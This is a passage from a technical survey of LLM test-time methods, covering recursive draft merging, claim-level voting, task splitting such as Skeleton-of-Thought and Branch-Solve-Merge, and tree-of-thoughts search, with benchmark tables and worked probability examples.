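*LLM-Blender* (2023), an early example, ranked the drafts and then had a small model, trained for the purpose, combine the top three into a new reply. *MLE-World* (2026) merges four candidate programs for machine learning competitions into a new one. Over eight-hour runs, it reached an average percentile of 47.2, against 39.5 for best-of-n. Part of that gap may be due to a weak baseline, because this version of best-of-n usually returned the first candidate that ran. In a separate comparison where each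 method started from the same programs, merging scored 20.6 and picking the program with the best measured result scored 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, repeat the merge over many rounds:

1. The model writes N independent solutions.
2. The program draws N random groups of K solutions each. The groups can overlap.
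3. For each group, the model reads the problem and the K solutions and writes an improved one. The N new solutions replace the old ones.
4. After T rounds, the program returns one of the solutions at random, or takes a vote.

With K = 1, this is self-refinement. A larger K lets a correct solution spread. Suppose N = 16, K = 4 and four of the solutions are correct. The chance that a group contains no correct solution is (12 × 11 × 10 × 9)/(16 × 15 × 14 × 13), or about 27%, so about 73% of the calls in the next round include at least one. If the model always picked out a correct solution when given one, the share of correct solutions would rise from 25% to about 73% in one round. Real models sometimes fail to do this, but the share still grows if they succeed often enough.

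Venkatraman and colleagues tested the scheme with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using N = 16, K = 4 and ten rounds. They gave voting the same number of calls, 160 per problem.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Self-refinement, ten rounds | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
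| Vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 48.2% |
| One merge of four solutions | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Recursive merging did best except on SuperGPQA, where the questions are multiple choice and voting works well. The comparison with voting equalizes the number of calls but not tokens, because each merging call also takes four earlier solutions as input. Self-refinement and the single merge used far fewer calls. Recursive merging also raised the score of a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

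Here, merging mostly spread right solutions that the first round had already found, although it can in principle solve problems that every first-round solution got wrong. In mathematics, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right solution among the 16) stayed about the same from round to round, while the accuracy of a typical solution rose towards it. In programming, coverage fell by 6% to 8%, so some problems lost all their right solutions. A larger N raises the accuracy that merging can reach, but right solutions then take more rounds to spread.

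### Models trained to combine drafts

Ordinary training teaches a model to solve problems but not to merge solutions. When Venkatraman and colleagues gave their model further reinforcement learning on single solutions, it got worse at recursive merging on four of five test sets. They trained another copy on a mixture of plain problems and problems accompanied by four candidate solutions, rewarding correct final answers. This copy beat the original model on four of the five sets, and it improved at programming even though the training data contained no programming.

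Training a model only to choose among drafts is simpler than training it to combine them. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) notes that a developer can check every candidate in advance, whereas each merged answer needs a new check. It also cites evidence that merged outputs often just copy one of the drafts, in which case a developer may spend computation on a rewrite and get only a selection.

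Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on the drafts instead of putting the drafts in the model's context. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each new problem, the program takes several chains of thought and adjusts the adapter with a few steps of ordinary training, so that the model gets better at predicting their text. The model then reads only the problem and writes a solution. The researchers had already trained the adapter's starting values on about 13,000 mathematics problems so that these quick adjustments would lead to good solutions.

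The hardest test supplied eight chains that all ended in a wrong answer, so voting would score zero. Across ten benchmarks, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged about 41% with the new method and 20% with the best method that put the chains in the context. A merging model trained on the same problems and target solutions did much worse, so the training data alone doesn't explain the gain. In a test with a smaller model, adapting to each chain separately and then voting scored 10.3 points lower than the new method.

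But when all eight chains were wrong, the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points higher still if it was given no chains and allowed to think for up to 16,000 tokens. The main practical reason to use the method is its performance on sets with a few right chains, at most three in eight, where it beat the fresh attempt by about 10 points. Such sets are also the worst case for voting, so the large margins over voting in these experiments are weak evidence about ordinary samples.

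The researchers took sets in which most chains were right and swapped the final answers so that the majority gave a wrong answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell by up to 64 points for a model trained to merge chains in its context, by up to 52 for an untrained one, and by 5 to 17 for the new method. A model asked to read several solutions and write an improved one may therefore rely largely on which final answer is most common.

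### Comparing drafts claim by claim

A factual draft usually mixes correct and false claims and leaves out some facts it should include. Errors lower its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, and omissions lower its recall, the share of the relevant facts that it includes. Choosing one draft keeps both its errors and its omissions.

Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, voted on claims instead. Their program samples 50 replies, splits them into sentences and groups sentences that mean the same thing. It drops any group below a minimum size, and the model writes a final answer using one sentence from each remaining group. When the answer is a list, the program treats each item as a claim and returns the items that recur. The table shows results with ChatGPT on QAMPARI, a set of questions with long lists of answers.

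| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| One reply without the items that rarely recur | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| The most typical of 50 replies | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| Items that recur across 50 replies | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Items that retrieved Wikipedia passages support | 13.4% | 29.8% |

Keeping items that recurred across replies reduced both errors and omissions compared with a single reply. Filtering one reply removed more errors but left out even more facts. The Wikipedia check was lenient, accepting an item if any of five passages supported it, and the average list grew from 7 items to 41. All the scores are low because the questions are hard for a model of that period. With the same 50 replies, a perfect filter could have reached a recall of 40.1%. This maximum recall is the claim-level equivalent of coverage.

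Recurrence mattered less in paragraph-length answers. On a set of ambiguous questions, a single reply contained 37.1% of the expected short answers, and the merged reply contained 44.1%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen groups gave 42.6%, so most of the gain came from drawing on several drafts. The longest of the 50 replies scored only 37.8%, so length didn't explain the gain.

Splitting and matching claims is awkward when drafts order or phrase things differently. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) avoids this step by generating the new text one token at a time. The model reads each earlier draft in a separate context, and the program combines the resulting predictions to pick the next token. This works only if the developer has access to token probabilities.

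All these methods assume that true claims recur more often than false ones. That tends to hold for invented dates and names, which vary from sample to sample. It fails for popular misconceptions, which *DECK* (2026) calls "entrenched" because the model repeats them consistently and with confidence. A biography could lose a true but obscure detail that only one draft mentioned and keep a familiar myth that appeared in all of them. Someone still has to check important claims against a source outside the model, including those that appear in every draft.

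## Splitting a task into parts and merging the results

A program can give each call a different piece of the task and join the replies, rather than collect competing drafts of the same text as in the previous section. Each call then has a shorter job, and the calls can often run at the same time, but the replies have to fit together.

### Alternatives and parts

Branches that look alike in a diagram can be alternative attempts at a task, as in self-consistency, or different parts of one result, as in Skeleton-of-Thought. One good attempt can be enough, but a result made of parts needs all of them. In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) describe self-consistency as a special case of their task-splitting scheme where every branch gets the whole problem and the merge is a vote.

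The odds of getting every part of a task right are very different from the odds of getting at least one of several attempts right. The following figures assume that errors are independent. If each of ten parts is right 98% of the time, all ten are right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If each of ten attempts is right 30% of the time, at least one is right with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Ten parts with 30% accuracy would all be right about six times in a million.

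The 97% is coverage, so an evaluator still has to pick out the right attempt. A scheme can also make several attempts at each part. With two attempts at each of the ten parts and an evaluator that always recognises a right one, the chance that the whole is right rises from 82% to 99.6%. Both figures assume that ten right parts make a right whole, an assumption that often fails for writing tasks.

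### Solving the parts in order

Least-to-most prompting solves the parts one after another, so that each call can use the earlier answers. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described two stages:

1. Decomposition. The model reads examples of problems split into easier ones, then splits the new problem in the same way.
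2. Solution. The model answers the subproblems in order. Each prompt contains solved examples, the subproblems answered so far with their answers, and the next subproblem. The original problem comes last.

In one example, Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The model first works out how many Anna has (7), then adds Elsa's 5 to get 12.

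Zhou and colleagues designed least-to-most prompting to help models solve problems harder than the examples in the prompt. One test was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". With least-to-most prompting, the model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", then adds the "g" from "learning". The examples in the prompt had two or three words. On twelve-word lists, a version of GPT-3 got 74.0% right with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. In most of the remaining errors, the model dropped or added a letter during a join. A twelve-word list needs eleven joins, so 74.0% corresponds to about 97.3% accuracy per join if errors are independent.

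The gap was wider still on SCAN, 99.7% against 16.2%. SCAN is a set of commands to translate into actions, such as "look thrice after jump", which means jump once and then look three times. Seven of the higher-scoring method's 13 failures came from treating "after" as "and", which merged the two halves in the wrong order, an error that translating each half correctly could not prevent.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%, though the gain was 6 points on problems that took at least five steps. This version put the split and the solutions in one reply, so it was close to plan-first prompting. The model could solve nearly all the problems it had failed when a person wrote the decomposition, so the main difficulty was finding the right split. Examples from one field also didn't transfer well to another. A prompt that showed how to split maths problems was little help with questions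 like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

### Expanding an outline in parallel

Working in order is slow, because each call waits for the one before. In *Skeleton-of-Thought* (2023), Ning, Lin and colleagues gave up the earlier answers in exchange for speed:

1. The model writes a skeleton of the answer, usually three to ten points of three to five words each.
2. A separate call for each point receives the question, the whole skeleton and the number of its point, and writes one or two sentences on that point only. The calls run at the same time.
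3. A program puts the expanded points one after another. No model reads the result.

If the skeleton takes t₀ seconds and the B points take t₁, …, t_B, the user waits t₀ + max(t₁, …, t_B), so the slowest point limits the gain. On one question, the wait for Anthropic's Claude fell from 22 to 12 seconds. Averaged over 80 questions, eight of the twelve models tested were more than twice as fast, and the largest speedup was 2.39 times. The scheme processes more tokens because every call reads the question and the skeleton again.

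GPT-4 rated the parallel answers at least as good as ordinary ones in about 60% of cases. The parallel answers did well on general knowledge and common sense, where an answer is a list of fairly separate points, and badly on mathematics, coding, estimation and writing. They were more diverse and relevant than ordinary answers but less coherent. The evaluation used no human judges because people would have recognised the format.

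In one estimation question, ChatGPT had to work out how many times the Earth has orbited the Sun since life began. Its skeleton was sensible, but the call for point 3 put the start of life at 3.5 billion years ago, while the call for point 4 used 4.54 billion years, the age of the Earth. The call for point 4 also divided years by days and got about 12 million orbits. The call for point 5 was supposed to state the answer but gave no number. When ChatGPT answered in an ordinary single reply, it got 3.5 billion orbits.

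Ning and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme ignores dependencies between points. They addressed this with a router, a model that identifies questions unsuited to a list of independent points and sends them to ordinary generation.

### Branch-Solve-Merge

In Branch-Solve-Merge, Saha and colleagues added a step for merging the results. One prompt has the model split the task, a second has it solve each part in a separate call, and a third has it combine the solutions. Ordinary arithmetic can replace the third prompt.

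The first task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. The model reads the question and proposes up to five criteria, such as clarity or relevance. For each criterion, a separate call scores both answers from 1 to 5, and a program adds up the scores. The program repeats this with the answers in the opposite order and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B on questions about writing.

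| Method | Agreement with human judges | Verdicts that changed with the order of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 43% | 51.7% |
| List the criteria, then apply them all in one call | 43% | 43.0% |
| Self-consistency, with as many samples as there were criteria | 52% | 35.7% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 55% | 17.3% |

Listing criteria improved agreement only when each criterion was handled in a separate call. Splitting improved agreement by only 3 points over self-consistency, which used a similar amount of computation, but it made the verdicts much steadier. With GPT-4, splitting raised agreement from 59% to 62%.

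The second task was to write a short story containing ten given concepts. The model divided the concepts into two groups, proposed a common topic, wrote a story for each group, and merged the stories. Llama 2 70B included all ten concepts in 28 of 100 stories with this method, compared with 22 when it wrote each story in one call. The average share of missing concepts fell from 27.2% to 14.7%. GPT-4 picked the merged stories 93% of the time. The merge step also revises the text, which may explain some of that preference.

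Of the 72 stories that still lacked a concept, 60 had lost it when the model wrote the partial stories and 12 had lost it in the merge. The merge prompt listed the concepts from both groups, so the model had the information to restore the missing ones, but in those 60 cases it didn't restore them all.

### A report written in separate calls

Suppose that a town council wants a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. A program makes an outline with four sections, on costs, routes, charging and a recommendation, and sends each section to a separate call together with the outline. Every section may read well alone, but the assembled report could have these faults:

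- The routes section and the charging section both explain that cold weather shortens a bus's range. Each needs the fact, and neither call can see that the other has explained it.
- The costs section spreads the price of a bus, 600,000 euros, over 12 years, which makes 50,000 a year. The recommendation assumes 15 years, which makes 40,000. If a diesel bus costs 45,000 a year on the same basis, electric buses are dearer in one section and cheaper in the other.
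- The routes section mentions "opportunity charging" without defining it, because the outline leaves charging to the next section. That section explains the idea but calls it "top-up charging".
- The recommendation refers to "the three long lines identified above", but the routes section identifies five.

The outline doesn't prevent any of this because it contains only headings, not the facts and terms that the sections share. A better plan would fix the service life at 12 years, choose one name for each kind of charging and assign the explanation of the effect of cold to one section. Ning and colleagues suggest the same approach for large programs, where the skeleton would specify each module's name, inputs and outputs before separate calls write the code.

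*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that AI research systems often reuse material from a few sources across sections, with small changes of wording. A model that judges the whole report often misses this repetition, so the paper's method divides the report into paragraphs before measuring it.

### What merging can repair

A person or model that edits the whole bus report can delete one explanation of cold weather, choose one term and define it at first use, and correct the number of long lines. The editor can also notice that 12 years and 15 years conflict, but can't determine which is right without a source. Changing 15 to 12 in the recommendation reverses the comparison that supports the advice, so that section also needs new reasoning.

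A merge also can't recover information that the parts left out. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, use the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose that one call gets 3, 8 and 5 and another gets 9, 12 and 10. If each returns its smallest number, the merge sees 3 and 9 and has no way to find the right answer, 5. If each returns its two smallest, the merge sees 3, 5, 9 and 10, which is enough. (Merge sorting, a standard test for Graph of Thoughts, avoids the problem by passing on every number.)

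They separate the losses with a product:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_parts

Here ρ is the share of the best possible score that the whole scheme keeps. ρ_task is the share an ideal merge could reach from perfect parts, ρ_merge is the fraction of that share the actual merge reaches from the same parts, and ρ_parts is the fraction of that result that remains when real, imperfect parts replace the perfect ones. With values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the scheme keeps their product, about 77%. A better merge prompt can raise ρ_merge but not ρ_task, which is limited by what the parts pass on.

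### Splitting a long document

Splitting can also help a model read a long text. Models make more mistakes as their context grows, so a program can divide the text into pieces, have a separate call read each one, and merge the findings. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites two difficulties from earlier work on this method: a piece may not make sense without another, and two pieces may contradict each other.

Xu and colleagues compared the method with a single call on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for Llama 3.1 70B.

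| Task | Whole text in one call | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best size of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Find the kth smallest or largest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Answer questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Summarise a text | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Name a speaker whose name is hidden in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped most when each piece could be searched alone. In question answering and summarising, medium-sized pieces did better than a single call on the unsplit text, but very small pieces did worse than the single call. Identifying the hidden speaker depends on how characters interact across the script, and no piece size beat the single call. Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens made no difference to speaker identification and lowered the score for question answering.

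The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated, because the best piece size was picked after seeing the results. However, trying each size on five documents usually found one that did about as well, so a developer can choose a size with little testing. The models also date from 2024, and splitting helps more when a model handles long contexts badly. GPT-4o found every key in a single call, so splitting could not improve its score. On finding numbers, though, it scored 0.33 in a single call, well below the 0.57 that the smaller Llama model scored when the input was split into pieces.

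### Research reports

Research systems gather evidence and write reports, and developers disagree about which of these tasks to split. LangChain's *Agent Architecture* explains that early versions of its research agent wrote sections in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were disjointed because the agents weren't well coordinated. LangChain now runs only the research in parallel and writes the report in one call.

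The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a system that still splits the writing but adds more coordination. Several planners search the web and propose plans, and further model calls combine and criticise them. The final plan lists the scope, questions and required cases for every section. Each section has an agent that receives the full plan, does its own research and writes the section. A global editor then reads the assembled draft, decides which section should cover repeated material and flags conflicts. Local editors revise one section each.

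Meituan's team compared versions of the system on two sets of research tasks, with models as judges:

| Version | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sections with editing | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| Separate sections without editing | 48.6 | 78.0 |
| One agent researches and drafts the whole report from the same plan | 45.6 | 78.5 |

Writing sections separately raised scores by 3 points on the first set, where judges check reports against facts and inferences from expert articles, and by much less on the second. The smaller gaps mean little because the versions used different amounts of computation and each report received only one grade. The result mainly supports splitting the task when coverage matters most.

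On a third benchmark, LongCat's reports were the most comprehensive of four systems' but less readable than ChatGPT's and Claude's, scoring 50.0 for readability against 51.5 and 51.4. The systems use different models, so splitting may not be the cause, but the team notes that LongCat's reports can be long, dense or repetitive. More editing helped a little in a separate test, where a model judge compared the edited report with the unedited draft on a scale where 50 means no preference. The edited report scored 50.4 after one round of an improved editor and 54.0 after three.

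This editing reduced repetition in one LongCat report on investment theory but left other problems. Two sections described the same study of share prices, so the global editor assigned the details to one section, and a local editor shortened the other and added a pointer to "S1.5". The final report kept the pointer, but the heading it referred to no longer showed that number. The report also lacked some required topics. The local editors work with facts and citations already in the draft, so they can't fill gaps in the research.

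These results conflict with LangChain's experience less than they seem to. Agents can split research well because they can look for different facts with little communication. Writing is harder to split, and a detailed plan and an editor only partly make up for the lack of communication. *CogGen* (2026) also writes sections in parallel under a common outline, then has a reviewer read the whole draft and accepts a revision only if the reviewer finds it clearly better.

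Other systems give up some speed to let later sections build on earlier ones. *Nomad* (2026) writes sections in order, and the prompt for each call includes the outline, the report's main line of argument and the text so far. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) writes one to three chapters at a time, records conflicts before writing, and checks consistency between chapters after assembling the report. Writing a nine-chapter report three chapters at a time takes three rounds, compared with nine if the chapters are written one by one and one if they are all written at once. Chapters in the same round are written without access to each other's text, so those that share figures or definitions are better written in different rounds.

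## Tree of thoughts: searching over partial solutions

Splitting a task requires knowing its parts in advance. In many problems, the solver finds out whether a step was good only after taking it. Tree of thoughts deals with this by growing several partial solutions, scoring them along the way, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. Best-of-n also scores several attempts, but only after the model has finished them.

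### States and design choices

Yao and colleagues call a partial solution a state, which consists of the input and the thoughts so far, s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. The input alone is the root of the tree, and each new thought leads to a state one level down. A developer has to make four choices.

Tree of thoughts requires choosing how much text makes up a thought. Yao and colleagues used a single word in crosswords, an equation in the Game of 24 and a short plan in a writing task. A thought should be small enough for the model to produce varied, promising candidates, and a whole book is too long to write coherently in one go. It should also be large enough for an evaluator to judge, so a single token is too small.

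The developer also chooses how to generate candidate thoughts. The model can draw k independent samples, which suits long thoughts such as plans because two samples will rarely match. Independent samples of short thoughts would often repeat each other, so the model instead proposes a list of different ones in a single call.

An evaluator can score each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". It can base the score on a few quick continuations (5, 5 and 14 add up to 24) or on common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). Or it can compare several states in one prompt and vote for the best, which suits qualities that are hard to rate in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage. Earlier search programs evaluated states with hand-written rules, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, or with a trained network, as AlphaGo did. In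 Tree of Thoughts, the language model that generates the thoughts also evaluates them.

The remaining choice is the order of the search.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search keeps the b best states at each level:

1. The program starts with a set that contains only the input.
2. For each state in the set, the model generates up to k next thoughts, and each of them makes a new state.
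3. The evaluator scores all the new states.
4. The program keeps the b states with the highest scores and discards the others for good.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the states contain T thoughts. The model then writes the final answer from the best state.

Depth-first search follows one line at a time and gives up on a state whose score is too low:

1. The model generates next thoughts from the current state, and the program sorts them with the most promising first.
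2. The program takes the first untried thought, and the evaluator scores the state it leads to.
3. If the score is at or below a threshold, the program prunes that state, along with everything that could have followed from it, and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise, that state becomes the current one and the search returns to step 1.
5. At the final depth, the program records the answer. When a state has no untried thoughts left, the program backtracks to the parent state and continues from step 2.

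Breadth-first search takes a predictable amount of computation, since each level adds at most b × k states. It suits short trees where a few states can cover the main options. Depth-first search suits longer problems where dead ends are easy to recognise, but it can backtrack many times, so it usually needs a step limit.

### A Game of 24, step by step

Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 again, with b = 2. Suppose that the model proposes four first steps and the evaluator rates the numbers left after each step three times. The program counts "sure" as 2 points, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0. With invented ratings, the first level might look like this:

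| Proposed step | Numbers left | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 |

The program keeps the first two states and prunes the others. The last state cannot reach 24. The third could have led to a solution, (9 − 3) × 4 = 24, but pruning it does no harm as long as another workable state survives.

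At the second level, the model might propose two operations from each state. From the first state, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10. From the second, 13 − 9 = 4 also leaves 4 and 6, and 6 + 9 = 15 leaves 13 and 15. Only 4 and 6 can make 24, so an accurate evaluator rejects the other two pairs. At the third level, the model multiplies 4 by 6, and a final call writes (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

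The two surviving branches contain the same two subtractions in a different order. A tree stores them as separate states, so keeping the second branch added nothing to the search.

### A rule-based version

Long (2023) independently proposed a similar scheme in the same month, May 2023, in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*. As Besta and colleagues explain, the main difference is that Long uses a separate checker for evaluation.

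Long tested the scheme with GPT-3.5 on small Sudoku-like grids, in which each row and column must contain every number once. A program checked the rules after each step and backtracked if the grid broke a rule or if it had already explored more than five continuations of the same grid. This solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of ten 4×4 puzzles and eight of ten 5×5 puzzles. Prompts with worked examples solved about half of the 4×4 and 5×5 puzzles, though the tree search could use up to 100 rounds of conversation per puzzle. The checker could detect broken rules but not legal grids that could no longer be completed.

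### Results on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles that people find relatively hard:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to ten rounds of refinement, with a program reporting wrong answers | 27% |
| At least one right among 100 direct answers | 33% |
| At least one right among 100 chains | 49% |
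| Tree of thoughts, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, b = 5 | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had failed by the end of the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. The model wrote the other equations anyway, since nothing in a single reply made it check whether it could still reach 24.

Coverage, the share of puzzles that at least one of the 100 chains solved, was 49%, which is lower than the average success rate suggests. If each chain had a 4% chance of solving every puzzle, coverage would be 98%, so the model's chance must have been far below 4% on many puzzles. The tree changed those odds by letting the evaluator reject a bad first equation before the model built on it.

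The tree cost 74 cents per puzzle, and 100 chains cost 47 cents. The paper lists 5,500 generated tokens and 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree. Its other figures match prices of about 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens, at which the tree would have cost only 37 cents. With 14,000 prompt tokens it would have cost 75 cents, so the 1,400 probably has a misplaced decimal point. If so, the tree used about 19,500 tokens, more than twice as many as the 100 chains. The price of one tree would cover about 157 chains, though the extra 57 would probably not close a gap of 25 points. In *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), a cheaper alternative, the model writes out a depth-first search within one reply.

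Tree of thoughts helped little on easier tasks. In a sample of 100 questions from each benchmark, a simple version raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA.

### Results in writing and crosswords

For the writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending in a different one of those sentences. The tree had two levels. At the first, the model wrote five plans and voted five times for the best. At the second, it wrote five passages from that plan and voted again.

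GPT-4 also scored the results for coherence from 1 to 10. Direct answers averaged 6.19, passages with a single plan 6.93 and passages from the tree 7.56. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree's passage in 41, preferred the single-plan passage in 21 and found the other 38 similar. But refining a direct answer for up to five rounds raised the average score to 7.67, slightly above the tree's. Refining the tree's passage raised its average to 7.91. The tree cost 32 cents per passage, compared with 7 cents for a single plan and passage. Since the tree has only two levels, each of which amounts to choosing the best of five drafts, this experiment provides little evidence about deeper search.

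The crosswords were a better test of search. Each 5×5 puzzle had ten clues, and each thought filled in one word. After each word, the program worked out which letters the remaining answers had to contain, and the model judged whether each clue could still be answered. The depth-first search pruned the state if any clue seemed impossible. The search stopped after 100 steps and returned the deepest state it had explored. The table shows results for 20 puzzles.

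| Method | Letters right | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree, returning the best state it had explored | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The fourth row shows the results when the true solution is used to pick which state to return, so it measures what the search found, whether or not the method could have selected it. In three puzzles, the search reached the full solution but returned a different state.

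Pruning improved results on average, but it also removed some correct answers. GPT-4 did not recognise some rare words, such as "agend", and labelled their clues impossible. Without pruning, the search found the solutions to four puzzles but returned only one of them. The search with pruning could not solve three of those four within 100 steps.

The last row suggests that backtracking mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the version in that row had at most 20 steps and could overwrite words it had already filled in.

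### Why returning to a partial solution can matter

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives a simple example of what backtracking can save. A solution needs ten correct steps in a row. From each correct state, the model generates the right next step half of the time and a dead end the other half.

If a problem takes ten steps and each generated step has a 50% chance of being right, a run that never goes back succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts. A program that returns to the last good state after every dead end needs an average of 20 generations, two per step. Starting again from the beginning after each dead end would take an average of 2,046.

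The saving depends on how unreliable the steps are. If each of twenty steps is right 98% of the time, restarting takes about 25 generations on average and returning to the last good state takes about 20. So backtracking helps most in long problems with unreliable steps, and helps less when the model is better. The example assumes that the program detects a dead end at once.

### When one state is enough

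Tree of Thoughts kept five states per level in the Game of 24. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that one is enough if the program knows the exact value of every state. They define the value O(s) as the average number of further generations that the best possible strategy needs to get from state s to a solution. The optimal procedure is then:

1. Keep a single best state, starting with the input.
2. Generate a next state from it.
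3. If the new state has a lower O, make it the best state. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Repeat until the best state is a solution.

If the new state is better, the program should continue from there. If it isn't, the program should continue from the old state, because a failed attempt does not change that state's value. The program never has a reason to return to a state that was already worse. The resulting tree is a single path with discarded states branching off it, which mathematicians call a caterpillar.

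The theorem counts only generations, not the time saved by exploring several states in parallel. It also assumes values that nobody has for a real language model. Keeping more states helps protect the search against wrong values.

The effect of noisy values depends on the kind of noise. If each rating has an independent error, the program can rate every state several times, combine the ratings and move only when the new state looks clearly better. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that the work then grows only polynomially with the number of generations that exact values would require. But if the same state always gets the same wrong value, repeated ratings don't help. In the worst case, even small fixed-percentage errors can force any method to generate exponentially many states. GPT-4's judgement of "agend" is closer to this second kind of error.

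Mo and Xin (2023), in *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models*, used the noise in the evaluator's ratings to help rank states. They sampled 20 ratings of each state at different temperatures and divided the state's value by the variance of the ratings, so that states with steadier ratings ranked higher. With Llama 2 70B, this raised success on the Game of 24 from 56% to 65%. The method can't correct an evaluator that is consistently wrong, because it favors steady ratings even when they are inaccurate.

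### Checking the 81% result

Azarmehr and colleagues report that their method solved 81% of the same 100 Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, while using 15,300 tokens per puzzle instead of 19,200. The token figure for Tree of Thoughts agrees with the corrected count above. The success rates are harder to compare, for several reasons:

- The 81% counts a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeded. If the runs were independent for each puzzle, a single run's success rate could be anywhere between 56% and 81%.
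- Each run stopped as soon as it found a valid solution. Tree of Thoughts completed every level and then had to choose an answer.
- The experiment did not test the procedure in the theorem. Because its values were only a model's estimates, the program picked any earlier state at random, with a strong preference for those that seemed closest to a solution. The tree could therefore branch.
- A difference of seven puzzles in 100 could easily be due to chance.

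The crossword comparison has a different problem because it limited Tree of Thoughts to 20 steps, while the original used 100. The new method got 50.0% of words right and the limited version got 39.5%, but the original got 60%. These experiments suggest that a narrower search can do about as well with less computation, but they don't show that it solves more puzzles.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

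Critics of tree search argue that it relies too heavily on the evaluator, which must choose well at every level rather than only once at the end, as in best-of-n. If only one path leads to a solution and the evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping it at each level, the path has a 73% chance of surviving three levels and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence by comparing tree search with best-of-n. They used a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model to write database queries and short Python programs. They first simulated evaluators that had access to the right answer but flipped their score in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. Tree search did worse than best-of-n when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate, and overtook it only at about 90%.

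They then tried real evaluators. The table shows results on Spider, a set of questions to translate into database queries. Accuracy is how often the evaluator scored a right query above a wrong one.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 with the result of running the query | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama with the result of running the query | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
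| Simulated perfect evaluator | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

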